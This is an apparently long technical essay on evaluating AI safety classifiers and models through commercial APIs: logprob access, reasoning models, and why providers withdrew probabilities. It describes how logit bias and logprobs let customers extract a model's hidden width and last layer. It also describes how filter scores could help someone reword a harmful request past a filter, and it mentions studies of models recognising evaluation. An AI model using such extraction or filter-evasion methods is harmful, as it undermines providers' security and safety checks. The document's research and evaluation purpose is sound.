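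Each position in the text has its own distribution, so each needs its own samples. At 1,000 samples per position, a 100-token test question takes 100,000 samples, and a benchmark of 1,000 such questions takes 100 million. Shuffling the questions changes the text before each token, so the ordering test would need new samples for every ordering. With 51 shuffles plus the original order, it would take 5.2 billion samples. An API that scores supplied text could run the same test in 2,600 requests, one for each of the 50 blocks in each ordering.

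Even that many samples would not be enough for Min-K%, which relies on the least likely tokens. A token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 will usually not appear in 1,000 samples, so its estimated probability will be zero, which has no logarithm.

Text alone can still reveal a leak if the model has memorised the test well enough to recite it. Oren and colleagues describe earlier work that prompted models to reproduce test questions or to complete them from their opening words. A long verbatim match is strong evidence of a leak if the question appears only in the benchmark. Failure to recite is only weak evidence against a leak, because a model can benefit from a question it has seen but cannot reproduce.

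Text-only access limits change detection much less than it limits checks for leaked questions, because the evaluator chooses the prompt and can put every sample at the same position. Small changes still take many samples to detect. If an update raises the probability of an answer from 0.70 to 0.71, an evaluator who counts answers needs about 33,000 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. The answer's logprob would rise by 0.014, which a few repeated requests could reveal if the API's own fluctuations are smaller than that. For larger changes, the text-only MMLU check did nearly as well overall as logprob tracking. It costs $332 a year, which is affordable for anyone monitoring a model without logprobs, such as GPT-6 Astra.

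## Reasoning models: when the final token's probability is misleading

Most of the methods described so far use the probability of a token in the model's answer. Reasoning models first write intermediate text, sometimes tens of thousands of tokens, which usually determines the answer before they give it. The final token's probability then reflects that one piece of reasoning, and another run on the same prompt might reason differently and reach another answer. This is the strongest technical objection to asking for logprobs.

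Let $x$ be the prompt, $r$ a reasoning text and $a$ an answer. The probability that the model gives answer $a$ is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

The sum covers every reasoning text the model could write. An API with logprobs returns only the last factor, $P(a \mid x, r)$, for the one text the model wrote.

Suppose a guard model classifies the same message ten times. Seven runs end in "unsafe" and three in "safe", and the final token has a probability of 0.999 in every run. The average probability of "unsafe" is 0.7 × 0.999 + 0.3 × 0.001, or about 0.70, but in any single run it is either 0.999 or 0.001.

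The 0.999 may still be the right kind of number for deciding whether to trust one finished answer. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the probability that a model will solve a problem, before it has started, from the probability that a particular answer is correct, given the reasoning that led to it. This decision depends on the second. But the ten runs contradict one another, so at least three are wrong despite a final-token probability of 0.999. If many messages produced such splits, the final token's probability would be badly calibrated for this purpose too.

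### How many runs probabilities can save

Evaluators therefore need repeated runs even with full probability access. They can count the verdicts or average the final-token probabilities, and both methods estimate the same quantity if the API samples from the distribution it reports. Write $p_r$ for $P(a \mid x, r)$ and $p$ for its average over reasoning texts. With $K$ runs, the variances are

$$\text{counting: } \frac{p(1-p)}{K} \qquad\qquad \text{averaging: } \frac{\text{Var}_r(p_r)}{K}$$

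Averaging removes the noise from sampling the final token but not from sampling the reasoning, much as in Miller's formula for benchmarks. The table compares three models that all output "unsafe" about 70% of the time.

| Final-token probability of "unsafe" | Variance × $K$, counting | Variance × $K$, averaging | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 in 70% of runs, 0.001 in 30% | 0.210 | 0.209 | 0.5% |
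| 0.9 in half of runs, 0.5 in half | 0.210 | 0.040 | 81% |
| 0.7 in every run | 0.210 | 0 | 100% |

Logprobs are almost useless for the model in the first row, but for the model in the second row, counting would take about five times as many runs to match their precision.

Reasoning seems to push models towards the first row. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) studied models that grade other models' answers, and found that the probabilities of the possible grades were often more concentrated after reasoning. The grades were often better without reasoning, especially when the researchers used the average grade instead of the most likely one.

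### What 30 runs can and cannot show

With $K$ runs, a message can have only $K+1$ different scores, from $0/K$ to $K/K$. At $K = 1$, the score is just the label. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) leaves single sampled verdicts out of its main comparison because the ties discard most of the information needed for ranking.

Thirty runs per message give 31 possible scores, enough for a rough precision-recall curve, but messages can still tie at the top, as in Hu and colleagues' refusal counts. A message that the model labels unsafe 99% of the time has a 74% chance of scoring 30 out of 30, and one that it labels unsafe 99.9% of the time has a 97% chance.

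Thirty runs are also weak evidence that a behaviour never happens. If none of them shows it, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/30}$, or about 9.5%.

In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) had to choose between counting answers and averaging probabilities, though their work was unrelated to safety testing. They altered the images in homework questions so that AI assistants would tend to pick a particular wrong answer, which could expose students who copied the assistants' answers. For each question, they needed a lower bound on how often an assistant picks that wrong answer.

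Their paper describes how to use logprobs when an API returns them. The evaluator adds up the probabilities of all tokens that express the answer, such as "C" with and without a leading space, and averages the total over repeated calls. Tokens missing from the returned list count as zero, which keeps the estimate conservative. The method fails if the API rescales the probabilities over the listed tokens, or if it samples answers from a different distribution than the one it reports.

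For their own results, Braun and colleagues instead counted 30 returned answers per question, because they wanted one procedure for Claude, Gemini and GPT models, whose providers differ in what they return. Counting even gives the better guarantee when all 30 answers match, with a 95% lower bound of $0.05^{1/30}$, or 0.905. Their bound for averaged probabilities subtracts $\sqrt{\ln 20 / (2K)}$, which is 0.223 for $K = 30$ calls, so the lower bound would be only 0.777 even if all 30 reported probabilities were 1.

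That formula is conservative, but without further assumptions no formula could guarantee more than 0.905 from 30 near-certain runs. A model that reaches a different answer 9.5% of the time would still produce 30 matches in a row 5% of the time.

If a guard model will run once per message in deployment, running it once on each test message gives unbiased estimates of its recall and false-positive rate. The evaluator needs repeated runs only to give each message its own score, for example to draw a curve or set a threshold.

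### Experiments with reasoning classifiers

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested how reasoning affects safety classifiers at low false-positive rates. They ran each classifier with and without reasoning. In both cases, they then supplied the opening of the verdict line and read the logits of "Safe" and "Unsafe" at the next position.

Reasoning raised overall accuracy but reduced recall at strict thresholds. For a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned as a guard, reasoning reduced recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 40.0% to 13.8%. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even for many misclassified messages, so a stricter threshold removed correct verdicts along with false alarms.

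To see how this happens, the researchers interrupted the reasoning after each token and asked the model for its verdict at that point. In one example, the probability of "unsafe" for a harmless message rose from 9% at the start to 99% by the end. Averaged over many false alarms, the probability also rose steadily as the model reasoned.

The scores still have some use despite the low recall with reasoning. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the fine-tuned model with reasoning caught 76.9% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. An operator can use the scores to reduce false alarms to 1% of harmless items, though recall falls to 13.8%.

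Chegini and colleagues also compared token probabilities with stated confidence. The table gives recall at a 1% false-positive rate for QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, averaged over nine data sets.

| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final-token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

The paper concludes that token probabilities substantially outperform stated confidence, but the table clearly supports this only without reasoning. With reasoning, the averages are 1.3 points apart, and stated confidence did better on three of the nine data sets. On OpenAI's moderation set, stated confidence caught 29.0% of harmful prompts, compared with 6.7% for token probabilities. But it caught none on four other data sets, so an evaluator could not rely on it. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the small number of distinct values that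 models state, which causes ties.

The researchers had some success with two remedies. The first averages the model's scores with and without reasoning. On CovidQA, a test of whether answers contain unsupported claims, QwQ-32B had a recall of 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the average. The second adds an instruction to answer "unsafe" only if the model is at least, say, 90% certain. On ToxicChat, this raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%. A customer with text-only access can add the same instruction, but the researchers also set the score threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, which that customer can't do.

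The experiment scored each item after one reasoning text, so it doesn't show how well an average over several would do. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, studied repeated runs, but without token probabilities. They asked three open-weight reasoning models questions from 17 tasks and tested how well three scores separated right answers from wrong ones. The scores were the model's stated confidence, averaged over the runs that gave the most common answer; agreement, the share of runs that gave that answer; and the mean of the two. The table gives each score's AUROC, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

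| Tasks | Stated, 1 run | Stated, 8 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Combined, 2 runs | Combined, 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71.3 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| Other science and engineering | 73.8 | 78.3 | 75.5 | 80.2 | 82.0 |
| Humanities | 68.5 | 72.6 | 71.3 | 74.9 | 77.0 |

On average, two runs with the combined score did better than eight with either score alone. Ties probably explain part of this, because two runs can only agree or disagree, and the stated numbers separate questions that agreement alone would leave tied. This helps evaluators with text-only access, since each extra run of a reasoning model is expensive. However, the questions had nothing to do with harmful content, and AUROC can be high even when performance at a 1% false-positive rate is poor.

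*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) comes closer to a three-way comparison, but its token probabilities belong to the stated confidence, not to the answer. The model states its confidence as a digit $d$ from 0 to 9, and the score weights every digit by its probability:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

If "9" has a probability of 0.6, "8" of 0.3 and "5" of 0.1, the score is 0.88. The text alone would give one of ten digits, so this continuous score could break many of the ties that Chegini and colleagues describe. The paper's "self-consistency" score is the mean stated confidence of the runs that agree, not a sampling frequency. None of these three papers compares the answer token's probability, stated confidence and sampling frequency on the same reasoning models.

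### Guard models that reason first

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight reasoning models for classifying content. The operator writes a policy, and the model reasons about whether a text violates it before giving a verdict. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, the verdict can be a single 0 or 1, or a structured record with the rule violated and a short explanation. The only sign of certainty in the guide's example record is the entry "confidence": "high".

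Anyone can run the models locally and read their logits, but the evaluator still has to find the right token. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) notes that reasoning models may produce control tokens or more reasoning before the digit an evaluator wants to score, as in the response format of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Code written for Llama Guard reads the first output token, so it would read the wrong one here. Even if the code finds the verdict token, that token's probability is still conditional on one reasoning text.

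OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports accuracy and F1 but no precision-recall curve. The accuracy test counts a verdict as correct only if it is right under every policy supplied. The larger model met this standard for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 52.2% for an internal OpenAI model. On ToxicChat, the larger model's F1 was 79.3%. A reader can't compare that score with the AUPRC of 0.626 that Meta reported for Llama Guard on the same data set, or work out recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

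Other work on reasoning guard models reports similar metrics. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) compares models with and without reasoning by F1, and *RealGuard* (2026) uses a weighted F1 together with response time. Chegini and colleagues' results make this a serious gap, because reasoning can improve a classifier's F1 while reducing its recall at the thresholds operators need. Scoring ToxicChat's 5,083 test prompts with 30 runs each would require about 152,000 reasoning texts, which may be one reason developers report only labels.

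OpenAI's own system avoids part of the problem by first using small, fast classifiers to select content that might be relevant, then applying the reasoning model only to that content. Such classifiers typically give confidence scores, so the operator can still adjust a threshold at the first stage.

A reasoning model's verdict doesn't always follow from its reasoning. In *GSPR* (2025), two reviewers examined 80 errors by a reasoning guard model and found ten in which the reasoning supported one label but the model gave the other. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would infer the wrong verdict in those ten cases. It would be worth checking whether the verdict token had an unusually low probability in such cases, since that might reveal the mismatch.

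Reasoning also complicates tests of whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Needham and colleagues (2025), among others, have observed this recognition in open-weight models, and that studies of it use different metrics. Some examine the model's internal representations, and others what it says or does. If an evaluator asked "Is this a test?", a model that answered directly would give a usable token probability, while a model that reasoned first would need repeated runs to estimate that probability. Ranking the two by these scores could mistake a difference in method for a difference in awareness.

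### Where token probabilities remain useful

The objection applies only when reasoning comes before the token of interest, and some reasoning models can answer without it. Chegini and colleagues turned reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning section, and for QwQ-32B the resulting token probabilities gave the best average recall of the four combinations they compared. A guard model's operator can choose to run it this way, but the method doesn't suit tests of a chatbot that normally reasons, because the probabilities would come from a mode its users never see.

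Reasoning has little effect on checks for leaked test questions, since they score the tokens of the question, before any reasoning starts. Estimating the probability of a rare harmful reply is harder. An evaluator with suitable access could generate ten reasoning texts and score the same harmful sentence after each. If every reasoning text gives the sentence a probability of about one in a million, ten runs are enough to measure a rate that would take millions of runs by counting. But if one reasoning text in a million makes the sentence almost certain, the ten runs will almost surely miss that text.

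The probabilities of the reasoning tokens can also be informative, but many providers refuse to show the reasoning or return logprobs for it. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a measure called DeepConf, the negative mean logprob of the $k$ most likely candidates at each position. It is higher when the model is more certain, because the other candidates then have very low logprobs. Three candidates at 0.97, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.08, while three at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1.24. Computing it requires only a short list of top tokens. The paper also measures confidence without logprobs, by regenerating a step of the reasoning several times and counting how often the new version is consistent with the original.

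Token confidence may partly reflect the length of the reasoning. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) describes a method that filters reasoning texts by token confidence, with reported gains for large models on competition mathematics. It also cites work showing that shorter reasoning is more often correct. If confident reasoning also tends to be short, some of those gains could come from length alone. An evaluator who can see the reasoning could measure length by counting words, without logprobs.

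## Model extraction and the withdrawal of probabilities from commercial APIs

Reasoning makes token probabilities less useful, but a provider may also withhold them because they reveal facts about a model that it wants to keep secret and could help a competitor copy the model. In March 2024, two research teams showed that customers with ordinary API access could work out part of the internal structure of OpenAI's models.

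### What logits reveal about a model's last layer

A model's hidden width is the number of values in each of its hidden states, usually a few thousand. The last layer multiplies the final hidden state $h$ by a fixed matrix $W$ to get the logits:

$$z = Wh$$

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width (GPT-4's has about 100,000 tokens), so the logits can't vary independently. Suppose a model has a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens. Its logits are $h_1$ for "unsafe", $h_2$ for "safe" and $h_1 - 2h_2$ for "unclear". The hidden state (2, 1) gives the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the background example. Other prompts might give 3, 1 and 1, or 1, 2 and −3, but the third logit always equals the first minus twice the second. Someone who saw only the logits would find that every further list is a weighted sum of the first two lists, and could conclude that the hidden width is 2.

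Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied this principle to real models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They sent more random prompts than the model's hidden width, put the resulting logits in a matrix, and used singular value decomposition to count its independent directions. For the open model Pythia 1.4B, whose true width is 2,048, they counted 2,047.

The same matrix also reveals the last layer, but only up to an unknown transformation. For any invertible matrix $G$,

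$$Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h)$$

so a model with the layer $WG$ and suitably changed hidden states would produce exactly the same logits. The researchers tried the attack on five OpenAI models.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of finding the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
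| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission in advance and confirmed that all five widths were correct, but it asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths. To keep the weights secure, the researchers did not extract the last layers of three of the five models.

The attack recovers only the model's last layer. In LLaMA 7B, for example, that layer has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the method to a second layer, and no immediate practical consequences of learning this one. They are concerned because nobody had extracted any precise information about a commercial language model before, and later attacks might extract more. The model's width also gives a rough indication of its total size, which companies often keep secret.

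Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096 for less than $1,000. The estimate is much less certain than Carlini and colleagues' results because OpenAI did not confirm it. The raw measurement was between 4,600 and 4,650. Finlayson and colleagues rounded it down to a power of two because most models have such widths and because corrupted data would make the count too high. But babbage-002's width, 1,536, is not a power of two. They also inferred that the model uses about 7 billion parameters at a time, which depends on the same guess about its width.

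### The role of logit bias

OpenAI's API returned only the top five logprobs per token, so both teams used logit bias to get the rest. They added a large bias to a few chosen tokens, which pushed those tokens into the top five beside the model's first choice. After subtracting the bias, they could compare each token's logit with that of the first choice, which revealed four logits per query.

Removing logprobs doesn't stop the attack if logit bias is still available. An attacker can adjust the bias on a token until the model outputs it, as in the one-bit threshold queries described earlier. Carlini and colleagues' best method of this kind needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when logprobs were available. When an API returns logprobs but doesn't accept logit bias, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover the full list of logits.

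Extraction is therefore a good reason to restrict logit bias, or at least to forbid using it together with logprobs, but a weak reason to withdraw a short list of logprobs offered without logit bias. Carlini and colleagues warn, however, that other settings, such as temperature, might also leak logits if customers can set them freely.

After Carlini and colleagues warned them about a model extraction attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. According to Finlayson and colleagues, OpenAI appeared to rely on extraction being expensive without logprobs.

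An earlier change probably restricted evaluators more. OpenAI's API once had an "echo" option that repeated the prompt in the response, and combining it with logprobs returned the logprob of every prompt token. OpenAI ended this combination in 2023, and Carlini and colleagues cite the change as an example of a security measure. The combination had provided the third level of access, the scoring of supplied text, which most tests for leaked benchmark questions need.

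### The same leak as an auditing tool

Finlayson and colleagues argue that customers gain more from this leak than providers lose. The set of logit vectors that a model can produce works as a signature, because even a small change to the last layer alters it. In a test on Pythia 70M, they matched an output to the exact training checkpoint that produced it.

An auditor could use this signature to infer what a provider has changed. If the logits change but the signature doesn't, the provider has probably edited a hidden system prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the signature changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. Logprob tracking, described above, can detect a change far more cheaply but can't distinguish these causes. Finlayson and colleagues also suggest that a small, structured change in the signature would reveal a LoRA update, but they had no efficient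 algorithm for detecting such a change.

An evaluator who knows a model's signature can also get the full logit vector with fewer API calls. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, calculating all 100,000 logits would take about 800 calls per prompt instead of at least 20,000. MULI, which needs every logit to detect harmful requests, could then have run on a commercial API. Scoring ToxicChat's 5,083 test prompts would still have taken about four million calls, in addition to finding the signature, which Finlayson and colleagues estimated would cost between $410 and $2,724 with logprobs. A provider that blocks extraction also prevents evaluators from getting logits this way.

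### Copying a model from its outputs

Distillation is a more serious commercial worry than the loss of one layer. A competitor collects a model's replies and trains another model to imitate them. With text alone, the training loss at each position is $-\log q_i$, where $i$ is the token the original model wrote and $q_i$ is the probability the copy gave it. With full probability access, the competitor can instead use the original's whole distribution $p$, and the loss is $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$. If the original samples its text at temperature 1 without a cut-off, the two losses are equal on average:

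$$\mathbb{E}_{i \sim p}\left[-\log q_i\right] = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

Training on text therefore moves the copy towards the same probabilities, but with more noise. In the three-token example, a single reply contains one word, while the logprobs also show that "safe" had a probability of 0.245. The noise averages out over millions of positions, so a competitor doesn't need to measure each distribution accurately. When the original model gives one token nearly all the probability, as often happens, the logprobs add almost nothing to the text.

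Practical obstacles reduce the benefit further. The copy has to share the original's vocabulary, or the competitor has to translate between the two. With a reasoning model, a competitor would mostly want to imitate the reasoning, which many providers hide anyway. Probabilities probably make copying somewhat cheaper, but text alone already gives a copier most of what it needs. Finlayson and colleagues similarly describe model theft as a known threat that full outputs only make more efficient. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether attacks like theirs add anything to the threat from distillation.

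The balance is different for a safety classifier. Its scores are the whole product, and a rival could train a copy with far fewer queries if the API returned scores instead of only labels. Someone trying to get a harmful request past the filter could also use the scores to see that a rewording is working before the label changes. That second risk seems a better reason to hide a live filter's scores from the public than anything in the two extraction papers, but it doesn't apply to an evaluator testing the filter for its operator.

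Probabilities can also reveal information about the input. Finlayson and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed hidden prompts from a model's full outputs. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes a similar leak from just the top 20 logits. The researchers trained simple classifiers on these logits to predict attributes of the input that the query had not asked about. The classifiers were less accurate than those given more complete data, but they still beat chance on many attributes, even when trained on as few as 100 examples.

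This kind of leak matters when one party supplies the input and another sees the logprobs, for example when a company's product adds confidential instructions to every prompt. An evaluator who writes the whole prompt learns nothing private from the leak.

### What OpenAI returns

A user on OpenAI's developer forum reports in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* that OpenAI has not returned logprobs for its reasoning models since it introduced o1-preview in September 2024. The same user reports that neither GPT-5 nor gpt-5-chat, a non-reasoning variant, returned them.

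Some later models returned logprobs when the customer turned reasoning off. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, and all four returned the logprob of the generated token. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives, but the other three returned a server error when a request asked for two or more. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. These results date from spring 2026 or earlier, and OpenAI may have fixed the errors since.

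When only two answers are possible, the logprob of the generated token is enough for Chu and colleagues' scoring rule. It isn't enough if a third answer is possible, because the evaluator can't tell how the remaining probability is divided between the other two.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove all logprob settings from a request unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support that value, so they apparently still accept requests for logprobs. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support it, so no setting makes logprobs available for the most capable model in the GPT-6 family.

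The same instruction covers temperature and top-p. Threshold queries, as published, need a temperature of 0 and an immediate answer, so this also rules them out on GPT-6 Astra, even if the API accepts logit bias.

### What Google and Anthropic return

Google promoted logprobs and then withdrew them from one of its APIs. In July 2025, Dong announced their official introduction on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, and recommended them for sending ambiguous classifications to a human reviewer and for checking whether an answer rests on retrieved documents. On 24 October, users of the separate Gemini API began to report that it rejected logprobs requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in Dong's example code. In the thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, users complained that Google had removed the feature without an announcement. One user found that Vertex AI still returned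 logprobs for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

By April 2026, Vertex AI was refusing requests for logprobs from Gemini 3 and 3.1 as well, according to users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. One user wrote that logprobs had also stopped working for Gemini 2.5. That may have been temporary, because J_Kvt reported in August, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that they worked perfectly with Gemini 2.5 Flash. J_Kvt asked Google whether their absence from newer models was a bug or a decision. The reply was that this was "WAI" (working as intended) and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models".

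Google's documentation doesn't reliably show which Gemini models return logprobs. The *Vertex AI release notes* for September 2025 to May 2026 record changes as minor as better-fitting shoes in a virtual clothing tool, but not the removal of logprobs. They give 16 October 2026 as the retirement date for Gemini 2.5, the last family that users reported as still returning them. Google's *Generate content with the Gemini API*, a reference page that already covers Gemini 4, still describes a setting for 1 to 20 logprobs per token but doesn't list the models that support it, so an evaluator has to send a test request to find out.

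Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's API, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both logprobs and logit bias as "Ignored". The API returns an empty field instead of an error, so an evaluation script that doesn't check for this could finish without collecting any probabilities.

The table shows the settings that matter to an evaluator in late 2026. The last row applies to Anthropic's compatible interface.

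| Models | Logprobs | Logit bias | Temperature and top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Unclear | No |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off | Apparently yes | Unclear | Apparently yes |
| Gemini 3.x | No | No | Deprecated |
| Gemini 4 | Unclear | No | No |
| Claude 4.7 and later | No | No | Default values only |

### Text-only workarounds are getting harder too

The last column of the table matters because evaluators without logprobs depend on sampling. On Claude 4.7 and later models, top-p is fixed at 0.99. If such a model gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, a message with a 99.5% probability of "unsafe" and one with 99.99% will both be labeled "unsafe" in every run.

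This affects only estimates of the underlying probabilities. If a product always runs at top-p 0.99, counting its replies still gives the right frequency of each reply in that product.

Repeated runs also cost more when each needs its own request. Google's reference page describes an option to request several replies at once while paying for the prompt only once. With a 500-token prompt, eight one-word verdicts would use 508 tokens that way and 4,008 as separate requests, before any discount for repeated prompts. Anthropic's compatible interface allows only one reply per request, and Google tells developers in its migration guide to stop requesting more than one from Gemini 4.

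The same guide tells them to remove prefilled replies, which Chegini and colleagues used to fix the position of the verdict. Without prefilling, an evaluator has to rely on the model to use the expected format.

Models with public weights have none of these restrictions, because the evaluator can run them and read every logit. They are useful for developing a method and for measuring how much accuracy it loses under restricted access, as Plaud and colleagues did. But an evaluator can't determine a closed model's calibration or rate of harmful replies from another model's logits.

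### Stated and inferred reasons

Providers have said little about why they withdrew probabilities. The closest OpenAI has come to giving a reason is an error message, quoted by a forum user, that reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." The message describes the rule but doesn't justify it. The reply to J_Kvt about Gemini 3 gave no reason.

Google's forum contains one explanation for the missing logprobs in a newer interface called the Interactions API. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, LossFunctionary asked why the API had no logprobs field. A respondent answered that Google had simplified the API to return a single best answer instead of several candidates. This explains why developers can't request several replies, but not why the logprobs are missing, since an API can report them just as easily for a single reply.

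Any other explanation for the withdrawal of logprobs is inference. One OpenAI customer guessed that the company had dropped them because it was already running a separate calculation to hide information about special tokens, but offered no evidence. Extraction and distillation are plausible motives, and OpenAI and Google did change their APIs in response to the 2024 attack, but none of the later notices mentions either motive.

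There is evidence against a purely technical explanation. In October 2025, Vertex AI returned logprobs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can reason before it answers. The Gemini API returned them for Gemini 2.5 Flash one day and rejected requests for them the next, though the customer's code had not changed. Google evidently could provide them and chose to stop, whether because of cost, secrecy or low demand.

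OpenAI's motive is harder to guess. If the company mainly wanted to protect the last layer, it would have little reason to return logprobs from the same model with reasoning off, since the last layer is presumably the same in both modes. It may withhold them with reasoning on because it thinks a final token's probability means little after reasoning, or because it wants to stop others from copying the model's best answers, which come from the reasoning mode.

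### Compromises and their cost to evaluators

Providers could limit copying and extraction without removing probabilities altogether. Some restrictions would hardly affect safety evaluators, but others would make their measurements impossible.

Returning only a short list of top tokens does little to hinder evaluators when the answer is a one-word verdict. But it rules out MULI and exact entropy, and it fails whenever a needed token is missing from the list. Forbidding logit bias in the same request as logprobs adds only a small further restriction. Evaluators can still use each feature separately, but can no longer use a bias to bring missing tokens onto the list. Carlini and colleagues estimate that their attack is ten times cheaper when the two features can be combined, so this rule would raise the price of finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 from $800 to roughly $8,000.

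Removing logit bias entirely gives better protection, but it would end threshold queries, which are the best substitute for probabilities on a text-only API. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens. Customers could still block certain words, but evaluators couldn't use the list to set a threshold.

Rounding is nearly harmless if the provider rounds logprobs rather than probabilities. Suppose two messages have "unsafe" probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999. Rounded to two decimals, both probabilities become 1.00, and an evaluator can't rank the messages. The logprobs of "unsafe" both round to 0.00, but those of "safe" are −6.91 and −9.21, so an evaluator who receives both tokens' logprobs can still rank the messages. Coarser rounding would mainly make changes to the model harder to detect. If an update raises a token's probability from 0.80 to 0.81, its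 logprob goes from −0.223 to −0.211, and both round to −0.2 at one decimal.

Adding random noise is a less attractive defense. Carlini and colleagues expect that enough noise would prevent extraction but could also make the model less useful. Evaluators and attackers could both average the noise away by repeating a query, unless the provider adds the same noise every time.

Rate limits can slow copying a model more than evaluating it, because copying usually takes far more queries. If a provider allowed 10,000 requests a day with one scored token each, an evaluator could score all of ToxicChat's test prompts in a day. Collecting 100 million tokens for distillation would take 27 years, and making the 40 million queries that Carlini and colleagues give as an upper limit for finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 would take 11 years. But Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare misuse, which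 used 1.9 million queries, would take at least 190 days under the same limit.

A daily limit on logprobs can also be too low to be useful. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user of an earlier Gemini model reached the limit after three calls.

Attackers can get around a rate limit by opening many accounts. Providers could look for suspicious use instead, but an evaluator's traffic, with thousands of short, often harmful prompts, may look like an attacker's. Both problems are easier to solve if the provider knows who the customer is.

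Google already lets security professionals approved under its Fairwind Program use "cyber-permissive" versions of Gemini 4 that other customers can't. A similar programme could give approved evaluators logprobs and logit bias, and perhaps let them score text they supply. Evaluators would have to wait for approval, and outsiders without the same access couldn't repeat their measurements. The provider could also turn away critics, unless auditors had a legal right to access.

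## Access for outside auditors: proposals, rules and practice

The European Commission has had such a right since August 2026. Other outside evaluators depend on what a company agrees to give them, and researchers disagree about how much access they need.

### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need far more than a model's replies to their queries. They distinguish black-box access, grey-box access, which includes output probabilities, and white-box access, and add two categories. "De facto white-box" access lets an auditor run any computation on a model through an interface but not copy its weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

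| What the auditor receives | What Casper and colleagues say it adds |
|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Attacks that use the probabilities to search for harmful inputs |
| Gradients | Faster and stronger searches of the same kind |
| Weights and activations | Attacks on internal states, and study of what the model represents |
| Fine-tuning | Tests for dormant capabilities that safety training has hidden |
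| Documents, code and data | Better-targeted tests, and tracing of faults to development decisions |

Only the first row concerns probabilities, and Casper and colleagues see little value in it. They describe many grey-box attacks as inefficient ways of estimating gradients, which an auditor with the whole model could compute directly. They don't discuss calibration, thresholds or average precision. White-box access would cover all three. But a provider could accept every argument in the paper, refuse to hand over the weights on security grounds, and see no reason to offer logprobs instead, so the case for logprobs has to rest on the measurements they make possible.

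Several of their objections to black-box testing also apply to probability access. A model accepts too many inputs for anyone to test them all, and logprobs give more information about each input without showing which ones to try. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. If an auditor wants to know whether a model answers conservatives and liberals differently, example replies can reveal a difference but can't rule one out. If no classifier could tell the user's politics from the model's internal states, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats both groups alike.

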